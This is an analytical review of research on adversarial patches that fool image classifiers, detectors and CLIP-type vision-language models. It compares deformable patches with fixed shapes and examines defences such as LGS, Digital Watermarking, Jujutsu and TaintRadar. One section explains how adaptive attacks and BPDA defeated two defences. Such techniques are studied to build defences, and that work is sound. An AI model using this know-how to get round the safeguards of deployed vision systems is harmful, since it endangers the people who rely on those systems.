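A circle of equal area would have an edge about 124 pixels long. Most people would call the five-pointed star a shape. The spikes of the 18-pointed star would be about 11 pixels apart at their tips and 5 at their bases, close to the width of the 7 × 7 pixel filters in ResNet's first layer. Such a filter would respond to the edge much as it would to a striped texture.

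The Fourier silhouettes fall in between. With K = 25, the finest harmonics add about 25 bumps to the outline. On a shape 160 pixels across, these bumps would be about 20 pixels apart, too far apart to form a fine texture but close enough to form an ear or a paw. The attack needed this detail, because shapes limited to a few harmonics often failed to produce the chosen label.

Baker and colleagues found that such local detail matters more to convolutional networks than overall shape. They altered silhouettes that a network had classified correctly in two ways. First, they rearranged the parts of each object, which kept many of its local edges but destroyed its overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28 per cent, but the network gave the same labels as before. Then they kept the overall shape and altered the local detail of the contour. People had no difficulty with these images, but the network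 no longer classified them correctly. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, also describes both alterations.

They also concluded that these networks do not treat an object's outer boundary differently from any other edge. If that is right, the distinction between a patch's outline and its texture matters for designing the attack but much less for how the network responds. A white spike against a dark photograph and a white stripe printed inside a patch may have a similar effect.

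The colour of the patch matters too. In the silhouette tests, changing solid black figures to red reduced the number of correct answers from 20 to 9, although the outlines were the same. With a red cannon, the network included "fire engine" among its top five answers. Fixing the patch's colour to white therefore removes the pattern inside it but leaves some surface information that can still affect the network.

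Burgert and colleagues found that transformers depend less on local shape than convolutional networks do. Yet ViT-B/16 was about as vulnerable as ResNet-152 in the white-patch test, although this finding suggests that transformers should be harder to fool with a white outline. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images depend more on colour, and those trained on satellite or aerial images more on texture, so results from ImageNet may not apply to them.

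Fine spikes do not fully explain how outlines fool detectors. The cross-modal patches had smooth outlines drawn through a limited number of anchor points, so they could not form narrow stripes. They still did far better than the basic shapes. However, the 100-ray version of DAPatch that Yong and colleagues tested did depend on fine details along its edge. Both kinds of outline can evidently work, and which one an attack finds may depend on how its designer describes the shape.

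For white patches on classifiers, two tests could help separate the explanations. Rotating a finished patch about its centre would preserve its area, edge length and spikes but change how its outline lines up with the photograph. If the patch still worked, spikiness in general might be enough. Smoothing the outline while keeping the area constant would remove the spikes but preserve the broad form. If that version still worked, the attack would depend on the broad form. Chen and colleagues report neither test, though they did photograph a printed white patch to see whether it still worked outside the computer.

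## How much does a free shape add against undefended classifiers?

Reshaping a plain white patch turned an attack that almost always failed into one that worked on up to a third of images. A patch with an optimised texture already works much of the time, so a better outline can add less. To measure how much, Chen and colleagues compared the full version of DAPatch, which also optimises texture, with five attacks whose outlines stayed fixed.

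### The comparison

The test images were 1,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet and 500 from a German collection of traffic signs. The attacks targeted seven networks, five convolutional and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B). Every attack was white-box and ran for 100 iterations, with the patch fixed at a random position.

Four of the five baselines were squares and circles with optimised textures. One square and one circle used the cross-entropy loss, following Brown and colleagues. The other two followed Karmon and colleagues, whose loss also favours the strongest wrong label. The fifth baseline, PS-GAN, uses a second network to generate patches meant to look natural and fool the classifier.

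The table gives the success rate of the best baseline in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, then DAPatch's rate, then the gain in percentage points.

| Network | 0.5% area | 1% area | 2% area | 3% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.5 → 78.6 (+0.1) | 95.1 → 95.6 (+0.5) | 99.0 → 99.1 (+0.1) | 99.5 → 99.5 (0) |
| ResNet-152 | 44.8 → 52.2 (+7.4) | 74.4 → 78.8 (+4.4) | 91.3 → 93.1 (+1.8) | 97.8 → 97.9 (+0.1) |
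| DenseNet-161 | 49.6 → 55.5 (+5.9) | 79.8 → 83.2 (+3.4) | 94.6 → 96.4 (+1.8) | 98.6 → 99.0 (+0.4) |
| MobileNet v2 | 58.0 → 65.8 (+7.8) | 86.7 → 88.9 (+2.2) | 97.2 → 97.6 (+0.4) | 99.3 → 99.4 (+0.1) |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 43.3 → 45.7 (+2.4) | 69.2 → 71.1 (+1.9) | 89.5 → 89.6 (+0.1) | 95.9 → 95.9 (0) |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.0 → 56.9 (+9.9) | 77.2 → 80.9 (+3.7) | 93.5 → 95.0 (+1.5) | 98.3 → 98.3 (0) |
| Swin-B | 37.2 → 39.7 (+2.5) | 77.7 → 79.6 (+1.9) | 96.6 → 97.1 (+0.5) | 99.4 → 99.5 (+0.1) |
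| Average | 51.2 → 56.3 (+5.1) | 80.0 → 82.6 (+2.6) | 94.5 → 95.4 (+0.9) | 98.4 → 98.5 (+0.1) |

The average gain roughly halves when the patch area rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent, and almost disappears by 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, DAPatch and the best baseline have the same success rate on all seven networks.

Comparing DAPatch with the best of five baselines is a strict test, but it mixes differences in outline with differences in loss. The closest match to DAPatch is the circle with the cross-entropy loss, because DAPatch uses the same loss and starts from the same circle. At 0.5 per cent, DAPatch beats that circle by an average of 6.8 points, with gains from 3.2 on EfficientNet-b7 to 11.3 on ViT-B/16. The gain on VGG-19 is 6.2 points, but the table shows almost none because the circle with the other loss did almost as well as DAPatch. On that network, a better loss was therefore worth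 about as much as a free outline.

The gain can also be measured by how much larger a circle would have to be to match it. On ResNet-152, the circle's success rate rose from 44.8 to 74.4 per cent as its area grew from 0.50 to 1.05 per cent. If the rise was steady, a circle would match DAPatch's 52.2 per cent success rate at an area of about 0.64 per cent, which is about a quarter more area than DAPatch needed. The same calculation at the 1 per cent limit gives a similar result.

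The multi-anchor version, which allows outlines that are not star-shaped, extends the gain to slightly larger patches. On ResNet-152, it beat the best baseline by 8.4 points at a patch area of 0.5 per cent, 7.9 at 1 per cent, 3.2 at 2 per cent and 1.6 at 3 per cent. The 1.6-point gain reduced the number of images that withstood the attack from 22 to 6 in 1,000.

### Small patches or hard attacks?

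The gain may shrink simply because the baselines leave less room for improvement. At the 0.5 per cent area limit, the best baseline failed on an average of 48.8 per cent of images, and DAPatch reduced those failures by about a tenth. At 2 per cent, it reduced the few remaining failures by about a sixth. The proportion of failures that a free shape removes does not fall until the 3 per cent limit, where too few failures remain for a reliable estimate.

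Targeted attacks help to separate the two explanations, because they are much harder and leave room for improvement even with large patches. Chen and colleagues aimed for the label that the network had ranked last. Four of the seven networks show the range of results:

| Network | 1% area | 3% area | 5% area | 7% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 8.9 → 9.1 (+0.2) | 46.2 → 48.7 (+2.5) | 73.8 → 78.1 (+4.3) | 88.3 → 90.2 (+1.9) |
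| DenseNet-161 | 11.5 → 13.7 (+2.2) | 49.2 → 55.3 (+6.1) | 74.5 → 77.8 (+3.3) | 92.3 → 92.6 (+0.3) |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.9 → 9.6 (+1.7) | 50.6 → 50.7 (+0.1) | 85.8 → 86.2 (+0.4) | 97.3 → 97.4 (+0.1) |
| Swin-B | 29.6 → 38.2 (+8.6) | 95.1 → 98.5 (+3.4) | 99.5 → 99.7 (+0.2) | 100 → 100 (0) |

In targeted attacks on ResNet-152, a free shape helped most when the patch covered 5 per cent of the image, although it added nothing at that area in untargeted attacks. At 1 per cent, nearly every targeted attack failed and the shape made almost no difference. Shape seems to help most when an attack is close to working, and small patches are usually that close only because untargeted attacks are so easy.

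ViT-B/16 does not fit this pattern. It showed the largest gain in untargeted attacks but almost none in targeted attacks at 3 per cent, even though the baseline succeeded half the time there and left plenty of room for improvement.

In these targeted attacks, the loss function mattered far more than the patch's shape. With a square patch covering 3 per cent of the image, attacks on ResNet-152 succeeded on 41.1 per cent of images using one loss and 22.6 per cent using the other.

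The targeted results probably also contain a copying error. At 1 per cent, MobileNet v2 and EfficientNet-b7 have the same DAPatch success rate, 7.6 per cent, and the same average area to three decimal places.

### Traffic signs

Chen and colleagues attacked three networks on traffic signs. The gain over the best baseline never exceeded 1.8 percentage points at any patch area from 0.5 to 5 per cent. On ResNet-152, the baselines' success rates ranged from about 15 to 84 per cent, so a larger gain was possible. Traffic signs have simple, standard outlines and few classes. Either could make the patch's shape less important, but no experiment tests this.

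The success rates for DAPatch may not be directly comparable with those for the squares and circles. Each of the 500 images counts for 0.2 per cent, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2. All 60 rates for the squares and circles are, but 10 of the 15 rates for DAPatch are not. A rate of 27.1 per cent, for example, would mean success on 135.5 images. DAPatch may have run on a different number of images, or its rates may be averages over several runs. Chen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which is large enough to matter when the gains are this small.

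### Could the gains be chance?

A different sample of 1,000 photographs would have given slightly different success rates. If two attacks succeed at rates p₁ and p₂ on n images each, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

When both rates are near 50 per cent and each is measured on 1,000 images, the standard error of their difference is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors, here about 4.5 points, roughly one time in twenty. When the rates are near 95 per cent, the standard error falls to about 1 point. With 500 images and rates near 50 per cent, it is 3.2 points, so none of the gains on traffic signs can be distinguished from chance.

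On ImageNet at 0.5 per cent, the gain from a free shape exceeds two standard errors on ViT-B/16, MobileNet v2, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, but not on Swin-B, EfficientNet-b7 or VGG-19. At 1 per cent, the gain exceeds two standard errors on ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 and is just below that threshold on DenseNet-161. At 2 per cent, the gain does not exceed two standard errors on any network.

These standard errors are probably too large, because both attacks used the same photographs. Both tend to succeed on easy images and fail on hard ones, so only the images on which just one attack succeeded help to measure the difference. On ResNet-152 at 0.5 per cent, there would be about 500 such images if the attacks' results were independent. If there were only 150, the standard error would be 1.2 points instead of 2.2. The published totals do not include the actual number.

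Across the untargeted, targeted and traffic-sign tests, DAPatch beats the best of the five baselines in 68 of the 85 combinations of network and area, and ties in the other 17. In 28 cases its lead is half a point or less, and with margins that small, chance would normally put a baseline ahead occasionally. Chen and colleagues seem to have chosen λ using the test images, which would favour DAPatch. The largest gains are too big to come from sampling error alone, but the very small ones are weak evidence that DAPatch is better.

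### Shape or position?

Even if the gain is real, it may come from the patch's position rather than its outline. Chen and colleagues gave each patch a random, fixed position to exclude this effect, but that fixes only the patch's centre point, so the rays can still extend towards the object.

A patch with a free shape can reach a long way while using little area. A ray of length a between two neighbours of length b adds two triangles with a combined area of a · b · sin 10°. If the ray is 60 pixels long and its neighbours are 5, the triangles cover 52 pixels, about a fifth of the area allowed at 0.5 per cent. The spike would be very thin, but it could touch an object far outside the original circle, which had a radius of only 9 pixels. The squares and circles could not extend in this way.

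Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured how much position can matter. They took square patches with ready-made textures, pasted them at positions two pixels apart across ImageNet photographs, and recorded ResNet-50's answer more than 100 million times. Their results for one patch, trained to look like a plate to the network, were:

| Patch size (pixels) | ASR at a random position | Images fooled from at least one position |
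|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 39% | 84% |
| 25 × 25 | 19% | 79% |

The last column exaggerates what an attacker would gain in practice, because an image counts as fooled if any one of thousands of attempts works. Kimhi and colleagues also tried a simple rule that needs no access to the classifier. A separate network marks an object's pixels, and the square goes where it covers the most of the object. With the larger square, this rule beat random placement by 6 or 7 points on four ordinary networks, though they give the average as 8 in their summary.

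That is about as much as DAPatch gained from a free outline at 0.5 per cent. The results are not directly comparable, because the ready-made textures could not adapt to each image and so depended more on a good position. Still, moving a square can yield as large a gain as Chen and colleagues credit to shape, and all five of their baselines had fixed positions.

A control experiment could separate the effect of the patch's shape from the effect of shifting the whole patch. After DAPatch finishes, the experimenter could place a circle of equal area at the centre of the deformed patch and optimise the circle's texture from scratch. Any advantage DAPatch kept over this circle would have to come from its outline or longer reach.

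### Smaller patches, with a gap in the record

At the 0.5 per cent area limit on ResNet-152, DAPatch's successful patches covered an average of 205 pixels, while the circle covered 253. If all of DAPatch's patches were that small, comparing the two at the same limit understates the benefit of shape. Extrapolating the circle's results to 205 pixels suggests that a circle of that size would succeed on only 36 to 40 per cent of images, whereas DAPatch succeeded on 52.2 per cent.

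The published average areas leave out failed attacks, which matters little here because those attacks added nothing to the success rate. But some of the successful patches may have been over the area limit. DAPatch succeeded on 522 images and the circle on 448, a difference of 74. If the patches on 74 of DAPatch's images had covered 0.6 per cent, an average of 0.38 per cent on the other 448 would still give the published figure. Oversized patches could therefore have produced the extra successes, though the area penalty makes it unlikely that they were far over the limit. The patch area for each image would show whether they did.

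Shape has a much smaller effect than area, though the exact size of the shape effect is uncertain. Doubling the area limit from 0.5 to 1 per cent raised the best baseline's average success rate by 29 points, while allowing a free shape at 0.5 per cent added 5 points.

Niederhut's detector study also suggests that a larger area strengthens the attack. After the T-shirt test of large and small patches, Niederhut designed a small pattern that could repeat across a whole shirt. It hid the wearer from the detector in 89 per cent of video frames, compared with 42 per cent for a single patch on the chest. The pattern had its own training procedure, so the larger area may not account for the whole difference.

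In another of Niederhut's results, shrinking the video frames to a quarter of their width and height cut the pattern's success from 89 to 7 per cent, even though the pattern still filled the same share of every frame. It had only one-sixteenth as many pixels, so perhaps the fine detail was lost. For detectors, then, area explains much of a patch's strength only if the network can still detect the texture.

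### Did the baselines get the same texture steps?

DAPatch reduces its texture step from eight brightness levels to one for the last 30 iterations. The smaller step can help a patch of any shape, because a pixel that moves eight levels at a time keeps overshooting its best value.

It is unclear whether the squares and circles also received the smaller steps. The appendix gives the step sizes in its section on the competing methods, beside a statement that some settings apply to "all experiments", which suggests equal treatment. But the smaller steps begin with "perturbation tuning", which Chen and colleagues introduce as a part of DAPatch that adapts the texture to the hardened mask. A square's mask is hard from the start, so there is no obvious point at which to switch to smaller steps.

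If only DAPatch had the smaller steps, some of its gain came from a better-finished texture. The smaller steps alone cannot be enough to beat a circle, because DAPatch had them at all five values of λ tested and still lost to the circle at four. The baselines had a different advantage, since they could use all 100 iterations to fit a texture to a fixed outline, while DAPatch's outline kept changing for 69 of them. Running the circle with the same step sizes, and for several hundred iterations, would show how much of the gap remains once both textures have stopped improving.

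### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

More recent related studies do not repeat this comparison between a free outline and a fixed one, both with fully optimised texture. Wang and colleagues optimised outlines without texture, Dutta and Zhang optimised texture inside fixed outlines, and Kimhi and colleagues moved finished squares around. However, two studies of vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, vary the shape of the altered region under otherwise similar conditions.

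Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, attacked CLIP-type models, which classify an image by finding the text description that best matches it. Their attack changes only the pixels on two thin lines that form an X. For comparison, they also tested a version that could change pixels anywhere in the image, selecting those where the gradient was strongest. Both versions changed 1,532 pixels, about 1 per cent of the image, and used the same loss, number of steps and step size.

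On 300 images, with three runs of each attack, choosing pixels freely produced the target label 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for the X. Hu and colleagues compared the two attacks image by image, which is not possible with the DAPatch results, and found a difference of 11.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.8 to 14.4). The gain from free choice is therefore real, and larger than most of DAPatch's. It probably overstates what a solid patch could gain from its outline, because the chosen pixels could be scattered anywhere. Each pixel could also change by only a quarter of the brightness range, whereas a patch can take any colour.

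Hu and colleagues also varied the X. Moving its centre or changing its angles made little difference, but thickening the lines or spacing them more closely, both of which add pixels, made the attack much stronger. This agrees with the ImageNet results, in which area mattered more than arrangement.

The advantage of the free choice did not carry over to models that the attack had not used. On the 214 images suitable for this test, the free choice produced the target label on the CLIP model in 203 cases and the X in 177. But LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave a target answer for 8 of the same images with the free choice and 9 with the X. A captioning model produced no captions that mentioned the target with either.

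The driving-assistant study by Guo and colleagues did find that the optimised shape raised the success rate by 1.2 to 2.9 points over a fixed square on four models that the attack had not used. With 992 images, the standard error of each difference is between 1.6 and 2.2 points, so no single difference can be distinguished from chance, although all four favour the optimised shape. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Guo and colleagues also tested their method without the step that crops each training image to keep the patch in view. Removing this step lowered the success rate on the same four models by 0.9 to 2.9 points, about as much as replacing the optimised outline with a square.

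## Does a free shape help against robust training and defences that look for patches?

Chen and colleagues also tested DAPatch and its five fixed-shape baselines on networks with special training, and on networks behind a defence that cleans each image before classification. A free outline gained at most 3.7 percentage points over the best baseline on these networks, compared with up to 9.9 on unprotected ones.

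### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training alters a batch of photographs to raise the network's loss, then trains the network to label the altered photographs correctly. The alterations are usually faint and spread over the whole image.

One of the four networks was trained with Fast-AT, a method that takes little compute because it makes each attacked image with a single gradient step. In this version, the attack changes no pixel by more than about 4 brightness levels out of 255. The other three networks come from the Feature Denoising project, which uses stronger attacks in training. Two of these three also have extra layers that filter noise out of their internal features.

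The robustly trained networks make many mistakes on clean photographs, and Chen and colleagues count those mistakes as successful attacks. Adv-ResNet-152, for example, misclassified 36.8 per cent of the images before any attack. At the 0.5 per cent area limit, the best fixed shape raised its error to 61.0 per cent, an increase of 24.2 percentage points, and DAPatch raised it to 62.5 per cent, an increase of 25.7 points.

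The share of initially correct images that each patch fooled is more informative. The table below also gives this share, assuming that images the network got wrong before the attack stayed wrong. The figure before each arrow is for the best fixed shape and the figure after it is for DAPatch. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Wrong before attack | ASR, 0.5% area | Correct images fooled, 0.5% | ASR, 2% area | Correct images fooled, 2% |
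|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-ResNet-152 | 36.8 | 61.0 → 62.5 | 38.3 → 40.7 | 87.2 → 88.2 | 79.7 → 81.3 |
| ResNet-152-Denoise | 30.1 | 61.7 → 62.3 | 45.2 → 46.1 | 87.8 → 88.0 | 82.5 → 82.8 |
| ResNeXt-101-Denoise | 20.5 | 51.2 → 52.9 | 38.6 → 40.8 | 84.2 → 85.5 | 80.1 → 81.8 |
| Fast-AT | 33.4 | 50.6 → 51.3 | 25.8 → 26.9 | 80.4 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 73.0 |

Adversarial training gives some protection against small patches. DAPatch fooled Adv-ResNet-152 on 40.7 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 52.2 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-152. But the robust network also made more mistakes on clean photographs, so its overall error rate under attack was higher. When the patch covers 2 per cent of the image, little protection remains. Feature Denoising kept 55.7 per cent accuracy against a ten-step attack that made faint changes, but DAPatch reduced the accuracy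 of the three Feature Denoising networks to between 11.8 and 14.5 per cent.

At 0.5 per cent area, a free shape added an average of 1.1 points on the robustly trained networks, compared with 5.1 on ordinary ones. Images that the networks misclassified before the attack explain only a little of this difference, since excluding them raises the average gain to 1.6 points. Patch area does not explain it either, because DAPatch's successful patches covered more of the image on the robustly trained networks (about 0.47 per cent) than on the ordinary ones (0.40 to 0.45 per cent).

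Across these four networks and five area limits, DAPatch won 16 of the 20 comparisons, tied three and lost one. The loss was on ResNeXt-101-Denoise at the 1 per cent limit, where DAPatch succeeded on 68.9 per cent of images and a plain circle on 70.5 per cent, although the circle had about 50 more pixels. This is an exception to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that DAPatch always does better on these networks, with a smaller area. Only one of the 20 differences exceeds two standard errors, about as many as chance alone would produce.

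None of this training involved patches. Training on patches can work much better, at least on an easy task. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) trained networks on square patches covering 7 per cent of the image, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks classified 92.3 per cent of patched images correctly when every patch targeted the same label, and 79.0 per cent when the patches targeted five different labels. The DAPatch experiments do not test whether such a network would also resist a deformed patch.

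### Networks trained to rely on shape

Chen and colleagues argue that a patch with an optimised shape might be especially effective against a network that recognises objects mainly by their shape. They tested this on two families of networks.

The first family comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings. Repainting destroys the original texture, so a network has to learn from shape instead. ResNet50-SIN learned only from repainted images, and ResNet50-SIN+IN from repainted and ordinary ones. ResNet50-SIN+IN-IN learned from both, then trained further on ordinary photographs. The second family consists of "debiased" networks, which learned from images with conflicting shape and texture and had to take both into account.

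The table gives results at the 0.5 per cent area limit. The last column subtracts the errors made before the attack.

| Network | Wrong before attack | ASR, best fixed shape → DAPatch | Points added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-SIN | 20.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% | 50.1 → 53.8 |
| ResNet50-SIN+IN | 3.5% | 44.7% → 48.1% | 41.2 → 44.6 |
| ResNet50-SIN+IN-IN | 2.1% | 44.3% → 44.3% | 42.2 → 42.2 |
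| ResNet50-Debiased | 2.3% | 44.0% → 46.6% | 41.7 → 44.3 |
| ResNet152-Debiased | 2.1% | 34.1% → 37.4% | 32.0 → 35.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that networks which rely on shape are more vulnerable to DAPatch. It added 53.8 points to the error of ResNet50-SIN (the paper gives 54.8 because of a subtraction mistake) but only 44.3 to that of ResNet50-Debiased.

The fixed shapes show nearly the same difference. The best one added 50.1 points on ResNet50-SIN and 41.7 on ResNet50-Debiased, a gap of 8.4 points. The gap for DAPatch was 9.5 points. So ResNet50-SIN is easier to fool with any patch, and the free outline accounts for only 1.1 points of the difference, with a standard error of about 3 points.

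ResNet50-SIN's initial error of 20.3 per cent suggests a simpler reason. The model was not trained on ordinary photographs, so it was probably less confident in its correct answers, making them easier to overturn with a patch of any shape. ResNet50-SIN+IN was trained on ordinary photographs as well as the same repainted images. DAPatch raised its error by 44.6 points, almost exactly the same increase as for ResNet50-Debiased.

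At 0.5 per cent area, a free outline gained 3.7 points over fixed shapes on ResNet50-SIN, which was trained to favour shape, and 7.4 points on an ordinary ResNet-152. If reliance on shape made a network more vulnerable to a free outline, the larger gain should have been on ResNet50-SIN. However, the two networks also differ in depth, and Chen and colleagues did not test an ordinary ResNet-50, the natural control. White patches would also have been a cleaner test, because the attacker can optimise only their shape.

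Debiased training seemed to help against patches in general. DAPatch succeeded on 52.2 per cent of images with the ordinary ResNet-152 and on 37.4 per cent with the debiased version. The success rate of the best fixed shape fell by a similar amount, from 44.8 to 34.1 per cent. These drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that DAPatch fools debiased networks about as easily as a normal one. The benefit of debiased training shrank as patches grew, and at 3 per cent area DAPatch succeeded on 94.5 per cent of images even with the debiased network.

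### Cleaning the image before classification

Two well-known defences leave the network alone and try to neutralise the patch first. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) relies on the fact that colours inside an adversarial patch usually change abruptly from one pixel to the next. As Chiang and colleagues describe it, the program measures this change at every pixel, rescales it, ignores values below a threshold and then computes

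x̂ = x · (1 − λ · g(x))

Here g(x) is the remaining local change, and λ (unrelated to the λ in DAPatch) controls the strength of the smoothing. With λ at 2.3, a common setting, a pixel with a local change of 0.3 keeps only 31 per cent of its brightness, while a pixel in a smooth area keeps all of it.

Digital Watermarking (DW) uses a different gradient, that of the classification loss with respect to each pixel. This gradient tends to be large where a patch influences the classifier's output, so DW looks for unusually dense clusters of large values and masks out those areas.

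DW removes such a region whether or not the image contains a patch, so it often deletes part of the real object from a clean photograph. Chiang and colleagues found that a network with DW correctly classified 59.3 per cent of patched CIFAR images (32 × 32 pixels) but only 45.3 per cent of clean ones.

Chen and colleagues tested both defences at the 2 per cent area limit:

| Network | Defence | Wrong before attack | Best fixed shape | DAPatch | Gain |
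|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | None | 0% | 91.3% | 93.1% | +1.8 |
| ResNet-152 | LGS | 3.7% | 51.4% | 53.9% | +2.5 |
| ResNet-152 | DW | 10.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% | +0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | +1.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LGS | 3.0% | 57.5% | 58.1% | +0.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | DW | 10.3% | 69.5% | 69.8% | +0.3 |

With a defence in place, the largest gain from a free shape is 2.5 points, just over one standard error, and the smallest is one image out of 1,000. Attacks had plenty of room to improve against both defences, so gains this small are stronger evidence here than on undefended networks that a free shape adds little.

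### How squares broke both defences

All the attacks in that table were adaptive, meaning that the attacker took the defence into account while optimising the patch. Chiang and colleagues had shown two years earlier how much this matters, using only square patches.

The attack on LGS treated the smoothing as one more layer of the network and computed gradients through it. The threshold has no useful gradient, but the multiplication by 1 − λ · g(x) does, and that gradient was enough to guide the attack.

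DW was harder because masking a region is an all-or-nothing step. A technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) got round this. The program runs the real defence when it computes the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but it still points in a useful direction.

The table shows how often the defended network gave the correct label, first when the attacker ignored the defence and then when the attacker took it into account.

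| Side of square (pixels) | LGS, ignored → allowed for | DW, ignored → allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78% → 14% | 56% → 13% |
| 52 | 75% → 5% | 49% → 8% |
| 60 | 71% → 3% | 45% → 5% |

Designing the smallest square patch to account for the defence lowered the network's accuracy by a further 64 percentage points with LGS and 43 with DW. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, letting the patch take a free shape lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. An attacker facing either defence would gain far more from learning how it works than from reshaping the patch.

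Chiang's squares also seem to have been stronger than Chen's deformable patches. They left a network defended by LGS with 14 per cent accuracy, whereas Chen's DAPatch left ResNet-152 with 46 per cent. The comparison is rough because the networks were different and Chiang placed the squares in the corners of the image. Still, it suggests that attacks on LGS can be stronger than 100 iterations at a random position allow, and that a better-optimised square might outperform the deformable patch.

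A free shape might matter more to an attacker who does not know about the defence. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes LGS as sensitive to a patch's size and shape. Chen and colleagues report only adaptive attacks on LGS, so their results do not show whether a deformed patch would get past it more often than a square one when the attacker does not know about LGS.

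### Defences that assume an outline

Some newer defences try to locate the whole patch, and a few make assumptions about its shape. Jujutsu finds the point that most influences the network's classification, after averaging over neighbouring pixels to reduce noise, and draws a square box around it. It then copies the contents of the box into an unimportant corner of a different photograph. If the network gives that photograph the same label as the first one, the box probably contains a patch. Jujutsu repeats the test with a second photograph to avoid false alarms. If both tests indicate a patch, it erases the box and fills the gap with an image-generating network.

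Jujutsu detected about 96 per cent of square patches covering 5 to 7 per cent of the image, across four image datasets. The defence assumes a square or circular patch, as its designers acknowledge. They had to switch to a rectangular box for rectangular patches, and they leave other shapes to future work, which might use several boxes of different shapes.

However, the box covers about 20 per cent of the image, or roughly 100 × 100 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, while a square patch covering 7 per cent is 59 pixels wide, so a moderately dented patch would still fit inside. A DAPatch with an arm more than about 50 pixels long would stick out, but Jujutsu might still detect it if the part inside the box was enough to change the second photograph's label.

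Jujutsu has a more basic problem with DAPatch, regardless of the patch's shape, because its test works on universal, targeted patches, which force the same label on any photograph. Most DAPatch experiments used untargeted patches optimised for a single image, and there is no reason to expect such a patch to produce the same wrong label on another image. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman tried to extend Jujutsu to untargeted attacks but report very limited success.

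*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence for object detectors that assumes patches are square. A small network, the segmenter, first marks each pixel as patch or not patch. An attacker can disturb this mask, so a second step, shape completion, repairs it. The program compares the mask with squares of several sizes at every possible position. If a square and the mask disagree on no more than a set fraction, γ, of the square's area, the program blacks out the entire square.

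For a patch of 100 × 100 pixels and a γ of 0.2, the program is guaranteed to cover the whole patch even if the segmenter gets up to 2,000 pixels wrong. This guarantee holds only if the patch is a square of one of the expected sizes.

An optimised outline could easily break that condition. At the 3 per cent limit, the white DAPatches filled less than half of their convex hulls on average. Any square around such a patch would be more than half empty, so the program would not complete it unless γ was above one half. For patches of unknown shape, Liu, Levine and colleagues therefore black out everything that either step has marked, which keeps the segmenter's mask but loses the guarantee.

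Losing shape completion might not matter much. The main measure is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. On everyday photographs with adaptive 100 × 100 patches, the undefended detector scored 14.4. Adding a basic segmenter raised the score to 18.7, training the segmenter against attacks on itself raised it to 40.5, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0. Completion supplied only 3.5 of the 29.6 points gained, but it supplied about a third of the gain on satellite images with 75 × 75 patches.

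Liu, Levine and colleagues trained the segmenter only on squares, but they also tested the defence against adaptive attacks using rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses with the same number of pixels. They report that the defence remained robust. All five shapes are convex, unlike the outlines that DAPatch produces.

### Defences without a fixed outline

TaintRadar, the defence that Li and colleagues designed for image classifiers, does not need to know the outline at all. It relies on the observation that a label forced by a patch falls further down the network's ranking when a small, important region disappears than a genuine label does. The program

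1. finds the region that most supports the current label and covers it with random noise;
2. picks the nine labels whose scores rise most as a result;
3. for each of them, finds the region that had been holding its score down;
4. covers only the area that all nine regions share, and flags the image if the original label falls more than two places.

The nine regions tend to coincide in a patched image, because one patch suppresses every competing label. In a clean image they are scattered over the object, so their shared area is small and covering it has little effect.

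Li and colleagues tested patches shaped like stars and lightning bolts on 200 photographs, with "toaster" as the target label. The star fooled the network on 156 photographs, and TaintRadar detected 92.31 per cent of these attacks, missing 12. The lightning bolt fooled the network on 158, and TaintRadar detected 90.5 per cent, missing 15. The detection rate for ordinary patches in the same corner, trained at a single size, ranged from 91.5 to 99.7 per cent depending on the settings, so the unusual shapes were at most slightly harder to detect.

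This is to be expected, because TaintRadar locates its regions using the last convolutional layer of the network, VGG16, which divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid. Each cell is 16 pixels wide, which is too coarse to register the points of a small star.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, move the camera and combine what it records from several angles, without locating the patch. They do this because a patch that works from one viewpoint may fail from another. They trained the defence with rectangles of random noise, then tested an object detector on computer-generated cars with patches of three shapes and equal area. The figures below are mAP scores, averaged over three attack methods.

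| Patch outline | No defence | Loss from patch | Embodied Active Defense | Loss from patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 63.4 | – | 75.9 | – |
| Rectangle | 49.5 | 13.9 | 63.6 | 12.3 |
| Ellipse | 56.4 | 7.0 | 70.3 | 5.6 |
| Diamond | 59.2 | 4.2 | 71.7 | 4.2 |

The test shows that the unfamiliar shapes, ellipses and diamonds, caused the defence no special difficulty. Wu, Yang and colleagues take its high scores on them as evidence that it generalises to new shapes, but these patches were also weaker against the undefended detector. Most of the defence's lead over that detector comes from its better score on clean images, and each patch lowered its score nearly as much as it lowered the undefended detector's.

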